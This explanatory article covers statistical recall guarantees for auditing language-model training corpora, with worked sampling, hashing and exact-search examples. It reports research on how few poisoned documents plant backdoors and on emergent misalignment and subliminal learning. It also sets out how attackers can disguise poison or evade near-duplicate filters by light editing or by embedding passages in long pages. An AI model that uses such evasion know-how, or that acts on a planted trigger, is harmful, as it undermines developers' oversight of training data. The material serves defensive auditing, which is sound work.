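# Recall Guarantees When Searching Huge Corpora for Rare Influential Items

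## What a recall guarantee promises

A language model learns from a training corpus, which can contain billions of web pages, books and code files. A few of these documents may be harmful, for instance because somebody planted them to give the model a hidden behaviour. To remove them, a developer searches the corpus, reads the results and deletes the harmful documents. The number deleted doesn't show how many remain, because a search that found 300 harmful documents could have missed three others or 3,000.

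A recall guarantee is a certificate that gives a lower bound on recall, or an upper bound on the number of relevant items missed, together with the chance that the audit procedure yields a false bound. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the search found, and a relevant item is a document that meets a definition the auditors wrote down beforehand. Much of the theory comes from law, where each side in a lawsuit must hand over the relevant documents among what may be millions of emails, and from medicine, where systematic reviewers try to find every study on a question.

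### The two-by-two table

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 documents, 100 of them relevant. A search picks 500 documents for review, called the flagged set, and the other 9,500 form the excluded pool. Each group contains 50 of the relevant documents.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged set | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Excluded pool | 50 | 9,450 | 9,500 |
| Corpus | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

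Five quantities follow from these counts.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of the corpus that is relevant | 100 / 10,000 = 1% |
| Recall | Share of the relevant items that the search found | 50 / 100 = 50% |
| Precision | Share of the flagged set that is relevant | 50 / 500 = 10% |
| Missed count | Relevant items in the excluded pool | 50 |
| Elusion rate | Share of the excluded pool that is relevant | 50 / 9,500 = 0.53% |

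An auditor never has the whole table, because they can count the flagged and excluded documents and have the flagged ones read, but they don't know how many relevant items are in the excluded pool (here, 50). To bound that number, the auditor draws a random sample from the pool and asks a labeller, either a person or a model, which of the sampled documents are relevant. The confidence level, usually 95%, is the minimum share of such samples for which the procedure would give a true bound.

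Precision is the easiest of the five to measure because it depends only on documents that somebody reads anyway. But it is a poor guide to recall. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) recounts a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched the files on a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. Their searches averaged 79% precision but only 20% recall.

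The elusion rate misleads in a different way. In the table it is only about half a per cent, even though the unflagged pool holds half of everything the auditors wanted. Grossman and Cormack give the extreme case of a search that flags nothing in a collection where 1% of documents are relevant. Its elusion rate is 1%, and its accuracy is 99% because it classifies every irrelevant document correctly. Compared with that useless search, the one in the table only lowers the elusion rate from 1% to 0.53%.

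To judge a bound on the misses, an auditor has to compare it with the prevalence:

recall = 1 − (missed items as a share of the corpus / prevalence)

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) work through the table's numbers in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. If 1% of a corpus is relevant and an audit proves that the missed items make up at most 0.5% of the corpus, it proves only that recall is at least 50%. If only 0.5% of the corpus were relevant, the same bound would prove nothing about recall, because the search could have missed every relevant item.

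So a bound on the missed count becomes a bound on recall only when the auditor also knows something about the total. The usual way to learn it is to read the whole flagged set and count what is there. Then recall is at least

found / (found + largest missed count that the sample leaves open)

and the auditor needs no separate estimate of prevalence.

### Three claims that share one name

Engineers who build search systems use the word recall for a different quantity, and a figure such as "99% recall" in the description of a search tool may well refer to that one. Many tools work on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a document, such that similar documents lie close together. Given a query, the tool looks for the *k* documents whose embeddings lie nearest to the query's. An exact comparison with a billion documents is slow, so the tool relies on an approximate index,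 which examines part of the corpus closely and overlooks some true neighbours. Dimitropoulos (2026), in *ANN Search*, gives the standard measure:

index recall = exact nearest neighbours that the index returned / *k*

Relevance does not occur in this formula. It compares a fast search with a slow one.

The weakest claim is about average recall over a set of test queries. In *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, Loh and Lee (2026) tuned three common kinds of index to an average recall of 99% when retrieving each query's 100 nearest neighbours. Among queries that resembled the stored data, between 5% and 19% still fell below 99%. Many of these may have missed only a few neighbours, since missing two of the 100 is enough to fall below 99%. But Loh and Lee also cite an earlier measurement on another index, where average recall over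 ten neighbours was 90% and 4.8% of queries returned none of their true neighbours.

Queries unlike the stored data did much worse. Loh and Lee sent text queries to collections of images and real user questions to collections of documents. When they had tuned the index without a log of such queries, between 51% and 99.6% of the queries fell below the target. An auditor who searches web pages with a one-line description of the harm may be in a similar situation.

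A stronger guarantee covers the recall of a single search, measured against its exact nearest neighbours. This matters when an audit runs one query for each known type of harmful document, because a query with zero recall leaves one type unsearched but barely lowers the average. Loh and Lee built an index that keeps each query's recall above a chosen level, with a chosen probability of failure.

Neither claim guarantees recall against everything harmful in the corpus, which is what an audit needs. Suppose a corpus contains 400 relevant documents and the auditor asks for the 100 nearest neighbours of one query. Even if the index is flawless and all 100 results are relevant, the search finds only a quarter of the relevant documents. Index recall can also fall sharply with little effect on the relevance of the results. Dimitropoulos reduced it from 100% to 40% on four sets of labelled images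 and found that the share of returned images with the right label barely changed, because the images that replaced the lost neighbours were about as close to the query. Index recall is therefore a useful check on one component, but an auditor can infer very little from it about how many harmful documents remain.

### Where a document can go missing

A relevant item can drop out at five points between the corpus and the final list of harmful documents. A random sample of the excluded pool reveals the losses at only some of those points.

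| Point of loss | What happens | Can a sample of the excluded pool expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The document does harm but falls outside the written definition | No, because the labeller applies the same definition |
| Representation | The extracted text or the embedding omits the harmful part, such as a passage near the end of a long file | Yes, if the labeller reads the original document |
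| Index | The approximate index fails to return a true near neighbour | Yes |
| Cutoff | The document scores just below the line for review | Yes |
| Labeller | Somebody reads the document and marks it harmless | No |

(Strictly speaking, an item that the definition leaves out is no longer a relevant item, so it never counts as a miss. It remains in the corpus all the same.)

When a search has several stages, its overall recall is the product of the recall at each stage. Grossman and Cormack consider a legal review in which keywords narrow the collection, a trained classifier narrows it further, and people read what is left. If each stage keeps 70% of the relevant documents that reach it, the whole process keeps 70% × 70% × 70%, or 34%. At 85% per stage, it keeps 61%. This calculation is correct only if each percentage refers to the relevant documents that survived the previous stage, which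 testing a component by itself on another collection does not measure. A good figure for one stage sets a maximum for the recall of the whole process but does not guarantee a minimum.

A recent comparison by the law firm Redgrave shows how much the labeller can affect measured recall. Redgrave ran two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt, according to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*. In one, a team of 24 people used technology-assisted review, in which a trained classifier chose what they read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, which quotes the study, says the software reported a recall of 100% because a sample of the documents it had discarded contained nothing relevant. An expert then read a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the process had treated each document, and the recall estimated from that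 sample was 64%.

Both figures can be correct. The discard sample covered only documents the classifier had rejected, and the study attributes the difference to relevant documents that the classifier had passed to a reviewer, who marked them irrelevant. No sample of the discards, however large, could have included those documents. A corpus audit therefore also has to check the flagged set, or at least the part that labellers marked harmless.

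### What "95% confidence" covers

Suppose an auditor reports with 95% confidence that the excluded pool holds fewer than 250 relevant documents. The corpus is fixed and the search has already run, so the number of relevant documents in the pool is fixed too. Chance enters only through the choice of documents in the sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's finite-corpus proofs likewise fix the documents, the true labels and the search, so every probability refers to the random draw.

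The 95% therefore describes the procedure. Webber (2012) explains in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that if auditors repeatedly drew new samples and recalculated the interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The auditor's one interval either contains it or does not. People often misread the certificate as a 95% probability that this pool is clean enough, but that would require an assumption about how likely different numbers of missed items were before sampling.

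Plain estimates of recall, given without a bound, are unreliable when relevant items are rare. In one of Webber's scenarios, a search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, a recall of 25%. The auditor samples 100 of the 100,000 documents that contain the other 3,000. About one such sample in twenty contains no relevant documents, which makes the plain estimate of recall 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search therefore benefit from keeping the sample small. A confidence bound removes this incentive, because a small sample produces a weak bound.

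A valid bound can still be too weak to use if the event is too rare for the sample size. Grossman and Cormack illustrate this with cancer diagnoses, of which Canada has about 617 a day. A survey of 2,400 Canadians on one day would most likely find nobody diagnosed that day, and the 95% interval would then run from zero to 57,000 people.

The 95% does not account for some other errors. If the definition of a harmful document covers only English instructions and the dangerous documents are in source code, the certificate is correct for that definition, but the dangerous code stays in the corpus. If the labeller cannot recognise a certain kind of harmful text, they will report none of it, even if they read every excluded document. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari explicitly assume in their main results that every sampled document is labelled correctly. They also require that nobody has used the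 sampled labels to build or adjust the search, because the calculation of the 95% holds only for a search fixed in advance.

Relevance labels are only an approximate ground truth, because they depend on who assigns them. Grossman and Cormack report that when two equally competent teams judge the same documents, one team agrees with at most about 70% of the other's "relevant" labels. More sampling reduces random error but not this disagreement.

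### An illustrative audit

In a hypothetical example, a developer searches a corpus of 1 billion documents. The search flags 10 million, and labellers review all of them, which leaves 990 million in the excluded pool. The developer wants to show that fewer than 250 relevant documents remain in that pool, because researchers have used 250 documents to plant a hidden behaviour in a language model. For now, we assume that the labellers make no mistakes.

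The target corresponds to an elusion rate below one document in about 4 million, or 0.000025%. If the corpus contained 1,000 relevant documents and the search had missed all of them, the elusion rate would still be only about 0.0001%. Rates this low are also hard to measure by sampling. A million documents drawn at random from a pool with 250 relevant ones would contain, on average, 0.25 relevant documents.

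The developer states the target as a number of missed documents because the danger comes from the documents that stay in the corpus, however many others the search finds. The recall needed to meet that target depends on how many documents the search finds, as the following figures show.

| Relevant items found in the flagged set | Recall if 249 remain in the pool | Misses that a recall of 99% would allow |
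|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% | 0 |
| 750 | 75% | 7 |
| 25,000 | 99.0% | 252 |
| 100,000 | 99.8% | 1,010 |

A developer who wants to miss fewer than 250 documents can meet that target and still be unable to prove recall above 17% if the search found only 50. If it found 100,000, the search can reach 99% recall and still miss about 1,000 documents, four times the developer's limit.

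## Which documents must be found, and how few can do harm

The limit of 250 missed documents in that example comes from experiments with one kind of document and one kind of harm. The number of documents needed to do harm is different for other kinds, and for some it is unknown. Before setting a limit, an auditor has to write a definition of "harmful" precise enough that two labellers reading the same document would usually agree.

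### Definitions by content and by effect

A labeller can apply a content-based definition by reading the document. An effect-based definition describes what the document does to a model trained on it, so applying it takes an experiment or at least an estimate. Developers ultimately care about the effect, but nobody can train a model with and without each of a billion documents. An audit therefore usually has to use content and assume that it indicates effect, which is safer for some kinds of document than for others.

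Judging relevance by a document's content is safest for dangerous instructions, such as a protocol for making a weapon, because the harm lies in the information itself. An auditor might define a relevant item as "a text that gives a step, missing from general textbooks, towards building the weapon". Someone with the right training can apply that definition by reading the text, and filters for dangerous knowledge can use similar rules.

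Poisoned documents are harder to define. A document is poisoned if somebody wrote it to change a model's behaviour, but a labeller can't see that purpose in the text, so the definition has to name a visible sign instead. In the best-known experiments, the documents contain normal prose, then an odd phrase, then gibberish. A rule such as "coherent text that breaks off into random characters" would catch them. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned a corpus with documents that read like routine technical writing, which the rule would miss. The auditor can widen the rule to cover any text that links an arbitrary cue to an out-of-place response, though labellers will then disagree more often.

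Documents that shape a model's persona, the character it takes on in its answers, are the hardest to define. A short story about a scheming villain harms no reader and matters only if training on it makes a model behave worse. An auditor who defines such documents by their content is therefore guessing at their effect.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well,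 and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination three times.

The planted behaviour, producing gibberish after the trigger phrase, was harmless in itself. An attack counted as a success if it raised perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200. No attack succeeded with 100 documents.

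The attack worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, although the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens, a share more than 20 times as large as the 0.00016% they made up for the largest. If success had depended on this share, an attacker would have needed thousands of documents to poison the 13-billion-parameter model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger would switch its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In tests of fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the clean data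 from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. In GPT-3.5-turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the switch to German work more than 80% of the time, again across a hundredfold range of clean data.

The word "near-constant" in the title is deliberate. For the GPT-3.5-turbo runs, the researchers fitted the formula

success rate = (2 / *n*)^(0.9^*b*)

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* the number of poisoned examples. For a fixed success rate, the *b* that this requires grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so it would be rash to extend this one to billions of documents. Their fit for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, showed no dependence on corpus size at all.

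The researchers acknowledge several limits. They tested no model above 13 billion parameters, and they don't know whether more complex behaviours need more documents. They also did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later safety training. Their own checks suggest that it may not, since further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor and a small set of corrective examples nearly removed it. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, describes the behaviours as low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more harmful ones.

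In later work, Hu and colleagues planted a more complex and more dangerous behaviour in the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, and the behaviour survived fine-tuning on clean data. When they poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, their best attack made the largest model misbehave at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of the test prompts, compared with 13% for the smallest. The success rate stayed above zero when they poisoned only 0.0005% of the corpus, or about 500,000 tokens. That is not much more than the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, but a reliable attack took far more text.

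In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) looked directly for a threshold. In 161 fine-tuning runs, they taught a model to take a hidden extra action when a trigger was present. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the number needed was much larger. The model never learned the behavior from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

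Some harms do depend on the harmful text's share of the corpus. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much corrupted text lowers a model's general quality, and found that the drop follows a power of the poisoned fraction. Memorisation is similar: *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted the same passages into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and models trained on the larger corpus memorised them less. A larger corpus therefore gives some protection against dangerous instructions that occur only a few times, but the protection is incomplete. In the smaller corpus, a single copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks, and larger models memorised text after fewer repetitions.

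### Why the missed count matters more than recall

If a backdoor needs about the same number of documents in any corpus, the developer has to miss fewer than that number. As the audit example showed, a fixed recall target can't ensure this, because 99% recall misses 10 of 1,000 poisoned documents and 100 of 10,000.

A developer who can tolerate 100 missed documents needs 90% recall if the corpus contains 1,000 relevant documents, 99% if it contains 10,000, and 99.9% if it contains 100,000. An attacker can therefore make a fixed recall target inadequate by planting more documents.

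High recall still makes an attack harder. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates a 0.13% chance that a comment planted on a web page enters a training corpus. To get 250 documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages. If the developer then finds and removes 99% of the planted documents, the attacker needs to get 25,000 in for 250 to remain, which means posting on about 19 million pages.

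That calculation assumes that the search finds this attacker's documents as often as everyone else's, and a careful attacker will try to prevent that. Suppose a corpus contains 9,900 crude poisoned documents and 100 well-disguised ones. A search that finds all of the crude ones and none of the disguised ones has 99% recall but leaves the one attack worth worrying about intact. A bound on the number of missed documents covers this case, because if at most 99 relevant documents remain, no attacker has more than 99 left, whatever the mix of crude and disguised documents was.

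### Looking relevant and having influence

A count of missed documents is useful only if those documents are the ones that do the harm. This may not be true of documents that shape a model's persona. After fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, a model may give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, a failure known as emergent misalignment. One explanation is that models learn villainous personas from their pretraining text and the bad examples only strengthen them. If so, an audit should look for the text the personas came from.

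Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to find it, using four open-weight models with 7 billion to 27 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned copies of each model on sound medical, legal or security advice, and other copies on subtly harmful advice in the same field. The copies trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, and the others almost never did. (An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Even an effect-based definition needs a cutoff and a labeller.)

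To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many thousands of features, each of which is active on a particular kind of text. They ran both copies on the same 44 prompts and calculated for each feature

shift = average activation in the misaligned copy − average activation in the aligned copy

Features for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role play had gone up, while features for refusals and safety advice had gone down. The researchers picked about 30 features per model by hand from those with the largest shifts.

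A shift doesn't prove that a feature causes anything, so the researchers turned up each candidate in a well-behaved model. Of 126 candidates, 25 produced misaligned answers. The strongest, which is active on attempts to unlock an "evil" assistant, produced them 62% of the time, against at most 35% when they fine-tuned the same model on bad advice. Features picked at random from the same pool had almost no effect.

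The researchers ranked one million web documents from an open training corpus, drawn equally from 24 topics, by the average activation of each of 23 features. The top documents were fan-site descriptions of villains, first-person accounts of coercion, and opinionated blog posts. The top documents for sarcasm shared a mocking tone but no subject, so a search by topic would not have gathered them. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned models on the top 1,000 documents for each feature, and the feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases.

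However, the models did not become reliably misaligned. For three of the features, the researchers made 1,000 training pairs, each with a model-written question and a retrieved document as the answer. A model removed web debris from the documents but kept their content and tone. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a run where 32% of the answers were incoherent. Human-written documents drawn at random gave similar results.

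The researchers then had a model write new question-and-answer pairs, using the retrieved documents only as a starting point. These synthetic pairs raised the largest model's misalignment rate to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs derived from one model's documents also raised the rate in another model. When the researchers started from random documents instead, the rate was 4.0%, so the subject of the retrieved documents contributed to the effect. But the subject wasn't enough without the question-and-answer form or the model-written phrasing, and the experiment can't separate the effects of those two.

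Looking relevant is different from being influential, and the study contains mismatches in both directions. The villain stories look like exactly what an auditor would want to find, but they had little effect. The bad advice from the first step had a large effect, even though its creators had already removed every answer that was overtly harmful or flagged by safety classifiers. An auditor who reported 99% recall for "documents about malicious characters" would have told the developer very little about how the model will behave. Influence scores based on gradients, the adjustments that a document would cause in training, are meant to measure the effect more directly.

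The web documents may still do harm. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned finished models on about a thousand documents at a time, and web text fits badly into the format that such models expect. They did not add documents to pretraining, where the personas would have formed, or remove them from it. They also had to use a public corpus as a stand-in, because the developers of the four models have not published theirs.

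### When the harm belongs to a set

Both kinds of definition so far treat each document as harmful or harmless by itself, which doesn't work for subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The experimenters tell a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it may well answer "cat". The lists cause this together, so a labeller could not pick out a single list responsible for it.

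Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer an explanation. For any training example, they calculate

score = log P(response, given the instruction and the prompt) − log P(response, given the prompt alone)

The score is positive if the instruction ("you love cats") makes the response slightly more likely. Most examples have nothing to do with cats, but nearly all have a small positive or negative score. When a model trains on many examples with positive scores, their small effects add up. Aden-Ali and colleagues used an instruction to answer in Spanish to select the highest-scoring examples from an ordinary dataset that contained no Spanish. A model trained on those examples answered in Spanish.

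Suppose 10,000 documents each contribute a ten-thousandth of a model's shift towards a bad trait. Deleting any one of them has no measurable effect, so an auditor who tests documents one at a time will call all 10,000 harmless. For this reason, lecture notes from MIT (2026) define subliminal effects as a property of a dataset.

It is unclear how much this should worry someone auditing a pretraining corpus. Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile. It disappeared when they updated all of a model's weights rather than a small add-on, and it mostly disappeared when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed between training and testing. But those runs used 10,000 examples, and a pretraining corpus is vastly larger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who studied poisoned data in *Homeopathic Learning*, conclude that whether a subset of a corpus is harmless can depend on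 the rest of the corpus.

An auditor can deal with such sets in two ways. One is to test each set as a whole. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a method that searches for a prompt describing what a dataset teaches. When the experimenters mixed biased number lists with unrelated ones, the prompts it found began to name the animal at about the same proportion of biased lists at which students began to prefer it. The other way is to define relevant items by origin, for example as every text that a particular model generated. Each document then either meets the definition or doesn't, so counting missed documents makes sense again, provided that the auditor can establish where the documents came from.

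### Choosing a tolerable missed count

The tolerable missed count is the largest number of relevant documents that a developer is willing to leave in the corpus. To justify that number, the developer needs evidence from a similar setting about how many documents caused harm and how many were too few to do so.

| Harm and setting | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger, pretraining (Souly and colleagues) | 100 | 250 |
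| Switch to German after a trigger, fine-tuning (Souly and colleagues) | Varies with the settings | 20 to 90 |
| Hidden extra action, fine-tuning (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fewer than 750 | About 1,000 in many runs |
| Memorising an inserted text, pretraining (Wei and colleagues) | None established | 1 copy, on some tests |
| Bad persona from human-written text, fine-tuning (Vetter and colleagues) | 1,000 | Unknown |

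The limit should come from the middle column. Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, so a developer who aims for "fewer than 250" assumes the threshold is at the top of that gap. A limit of 100 is easier to defend, but it doesn't prove safety. Of the 72 models, 24 had 100 poisoned documents, and all 24 attacks failed. If each attack had a chance *p* of working, all 24 would fail with probability (1 − *p*)^24, which is about 5% when *p* is 12%. So if we treat the models as alike, the experiment can't rule out that 100 documents work in roughly one training run out of eight.

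Differences in training require a further margin. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, the number of examples needed varied from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model. A cautious developer might therefore divide 100 by 4.5, the ratio of 90 to 20, to get 22. This would make the audit harder. In a pool of 990 million documents, the developer would have to prove an elusion rate no higher than about one in 45 million (for 22 misses), instead of one in 4 million (for 249 misses).

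The choice of unit also affects the count. The poisoned documents in the pretraining experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, and Anthropic points out that an attacker who is certain of getting one page into the corpus could make that page longer. It is safer to count fixed-length passages instead of whole files, and to include every copy of a duplicate.

A developer may want to leave not even one complete protocol for something dangerous in the pool, but a limit of zero is practically impossible to certify by sampling. If one relevant document remains, a random sample of half the pool has an even chance of missing it, and 95% confidence would require reading 95% of the pool. The developer can instead set a small positive limit and support it by testing whether a model trained on that many copies can reproduce the text.

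Nobody has published a threshold for backdoors in the pretraining of models well above 13 billion parameters, or for personas formed in pretraining. The more dangerous behaviour that Hu and colleagues studied also has no known threshold, because their attack still had some success at the lowest rate they tried. A developer can run their own experiments, adding known numbers of documents to small training runs until the behaviour appears. The result may not carry over to a large model, since Hu and colleagues' attack worked better as models grew. Without evidence of a threshold, the developer can still report an upper bound on the number of documents missed, but has no grounds for calling it tolerable.

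## Filtering by exact text, near-duplicate hashing and classifiers

After settling on a definition and a tolerable number of misses, the auditor must reduce billions of documents to a flagged set small enough to read. Three methods use little enough compute to run on a whole corpus. Exact search finds known strings, near-duplicate hashing finds edited copies of known documents, and a classifier finds documents that resemble labelled examples. Exact search has complete recall, but only for the strings it is given. For hashing, the auditor can calculate the probability of catching each copy. A classifier has no recall guarantee until someone measures its misses.

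### Exact search

When a developer has discovered a backdoor's trigger phrase and wants every document that contains it, scanning the whole corpus for each query would be slow. Search tools therefore build a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates this with the word "banana". The strings that start at its six letters are, in alphabetical order, a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. A search for "ana" works like a dictionary lookup and finds the two entries that begin with it, "ana" and "anana". All occurrences of a string are next to each other in the sorted list, so the search can't miss one. Each comparison halves the remaining range, so about 40 are enough for a trillion positions.

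*Infini-gram* (2024) brought this method to corpora of trillions of tokens, with an index several times as large as the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a compressed relative of the suffix array, only 44% as large as the text, and indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine. It split the largest corpora into parts, but searching all the parts gives the same result as searching a single index, so a larger corpus takes more time and storage without reducing recall.

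The guarantee covers only the string as the index stores it. Infini-gram stores tokens, and a tokeniser may split the same phrase differently after a space than after a bracket. Xu and colleagues avoid that problem by indexing raw bytes, but a capital letter or a curly quotation mark still makes a different string. The auditor also has to index the cleaned text that the model trained on, because programs that extract text from web pages can drop or join words. Recall is undefined for paraphrases and translations, because nobody has listed the strings that would count.

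Searching for fragments is one way to tolerate small edits. To find test questions that had leaked into web text, Xu and colleagues cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces, one starting at each word, and called the question "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces occurred somewhere in the corpus. If one word is changed, only the pieces that contain it stop matching. But each piece covers roughly eight words, so an attacker who replaces every eighth word stops nearly all of them from matching.

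*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches directly for similar phrases in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. It compares words by their embeddings and allows substitutions, insertions and deletions. It builds candidate phrases word by word and drops any beginning that never occurs in the corpus, which loses no matches because a phrase can't occur if its beginning doesn't. The search finds every phrase above a chosen similarity cutoff, and it found leaked test questions that exact matching had missed. However, phrases with similar words can differ in meaning, such as "gold medal" and "bronze medals", which score about 0.62. A full rewrite in a different word order can still fall below any useful cutoff.

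### Near-duplicate hashing

An auditor who has found one harmful document will also want to find its edited copies. Exact matching of whole documents finds few of them. In a test on 13,197 user prompts, *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a capture rate of 5.81% for byte-exact matching and 31.32% for MinHash, the standard method for near-duplicates.

MinHash treats a document as a set of shingles, which are short overlapping runs of words or characters. The similarity of two documents is

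*s* = shingles that both contain / distinct shingles that either contains

Comparing every pair of documents this way would take far too long. MinHash instead uses a hash function to give each shingle a random-looking number, and keeps only the smallest number for each document. The shingle with the smallest number across two documents is equally likely to be any of their distinct shingles, so it appears in both with probability *s*. When it does, the two documents have the same smallest number.

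A single agreement is weak evidence, so the computer repeats this with many hash functions and divides the results into *b* bands of *r* numbers each. It reports a pair if the two documents agree on every number in at least one band. The probability follows in four steps:

- All *r* numbers in a given band agree with probability *s*^*r*.
- At least one number in that band differs with probability 1 − *s*^*r*.
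- Every band contains a difference with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.
- The method catches the pair with probability 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

With *r* = 5 and *b* = 20, a pair with similarity 0.8 matches in a given band with probability 0.8^5, or 0.328. The pair fails to match in all 20 bands with probability 0.672^20, or about 0.0004, so the method catches it with probability 0.9996. For a pair with similarity 0.5, that probability is only 0.47.

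Developers often choose stricter settings, because they want to delete duplicates without deleting documents that are merely alike. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses 14 bands of 8 for a multilingual training corpus, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) uses 8 bands of 8 for a corpus of old Polish texts. The formula gives these chances of catching a pair:

| Bands | Similarity 0.5 | Similarity 0.8 | Similarity 0.9 |
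|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bands of 5 | 47% | 99.96% | Over 99.99% |
| 14 bands of 8 | 5% | 92% | 99.96% |
| 8 bands of 8 | 3% | 77% | 99% |

Later steps can reduce these chances. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* keeps a reported pair only if its estimated similarity is at least 0.8, and a pair whose true similarity is exactly 0.8 passes that check only about half the time. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) skipped such a check because its developers cared more about recall. They also lowercased the text and removed punctuation and accents before hashing, so that trivial differences would not hide a match.

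The probability in the formula is over the random choice of hash functions, for two fixed documents. It doesn't mean that the method finds 99.96% of the harmful documents in a corpus. A second run with the same hash functions misses the same pairs, but a run with new functions may catch some of them. With 20 bands of 5, one run misses a pair with similarity 0.5 with probability 0.53, and two independent runs both miss it with probability 0.53 × 0.53, or 28%. The formula also assumes that nobody wrote the documents knowing the hash functions. An attacker who knows them can keep editing a copy until the method misses it.

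Even an attacker who doesn't know the filter's settings can lower the similarity with fairly light editing. Suppose the shingles are five words long and the attacker replaces every tenth word. Half of the shingles then contain a replaced word, and the two versions share only the other half, so their Jaccard similarity *s* is 0.5 / 1.5, or one third. The chance of catching the copy is 8% with 20 bands of 5 hashes, and about 0.1% with 8 bands of 8.

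Hiding a passage in a longer page works even better. If a harmful passage has 200 shingles and the page around it has 1,800 others, their similarity is only 0.1, and 20 bands of 5 have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of catching the pair. Contained text can also survive near-duplicate removal when there is no attacker. *Wieszcz-XIX* reports that after this step, 180 of 2,944 sampled documents, about 6%, were still at least half contained in the rest of the corpus. An auditor can reduce this problem by hashing fixed-length passages instead of whole documents.

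### Two filters for dangerous knowledge

A classifier can flag a document that shares no text with any known example. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Its first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from relevant research papers. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus without further checks. The others can go to a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents.

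They tried several combinations on a web corpus of 410 million documents and on a smaller, more scientific set of 89 million used in the final phase of training. The table's two biology columns measure knowledge related to bioweapons, one with multiple-choice questions and the other with a harder version that hides the options. Guessing would score about 25% on either.

| Filter | Web documents removed | Final-phase documents removed | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | General knowledge |
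|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist alone in both phases | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added in the final phase | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

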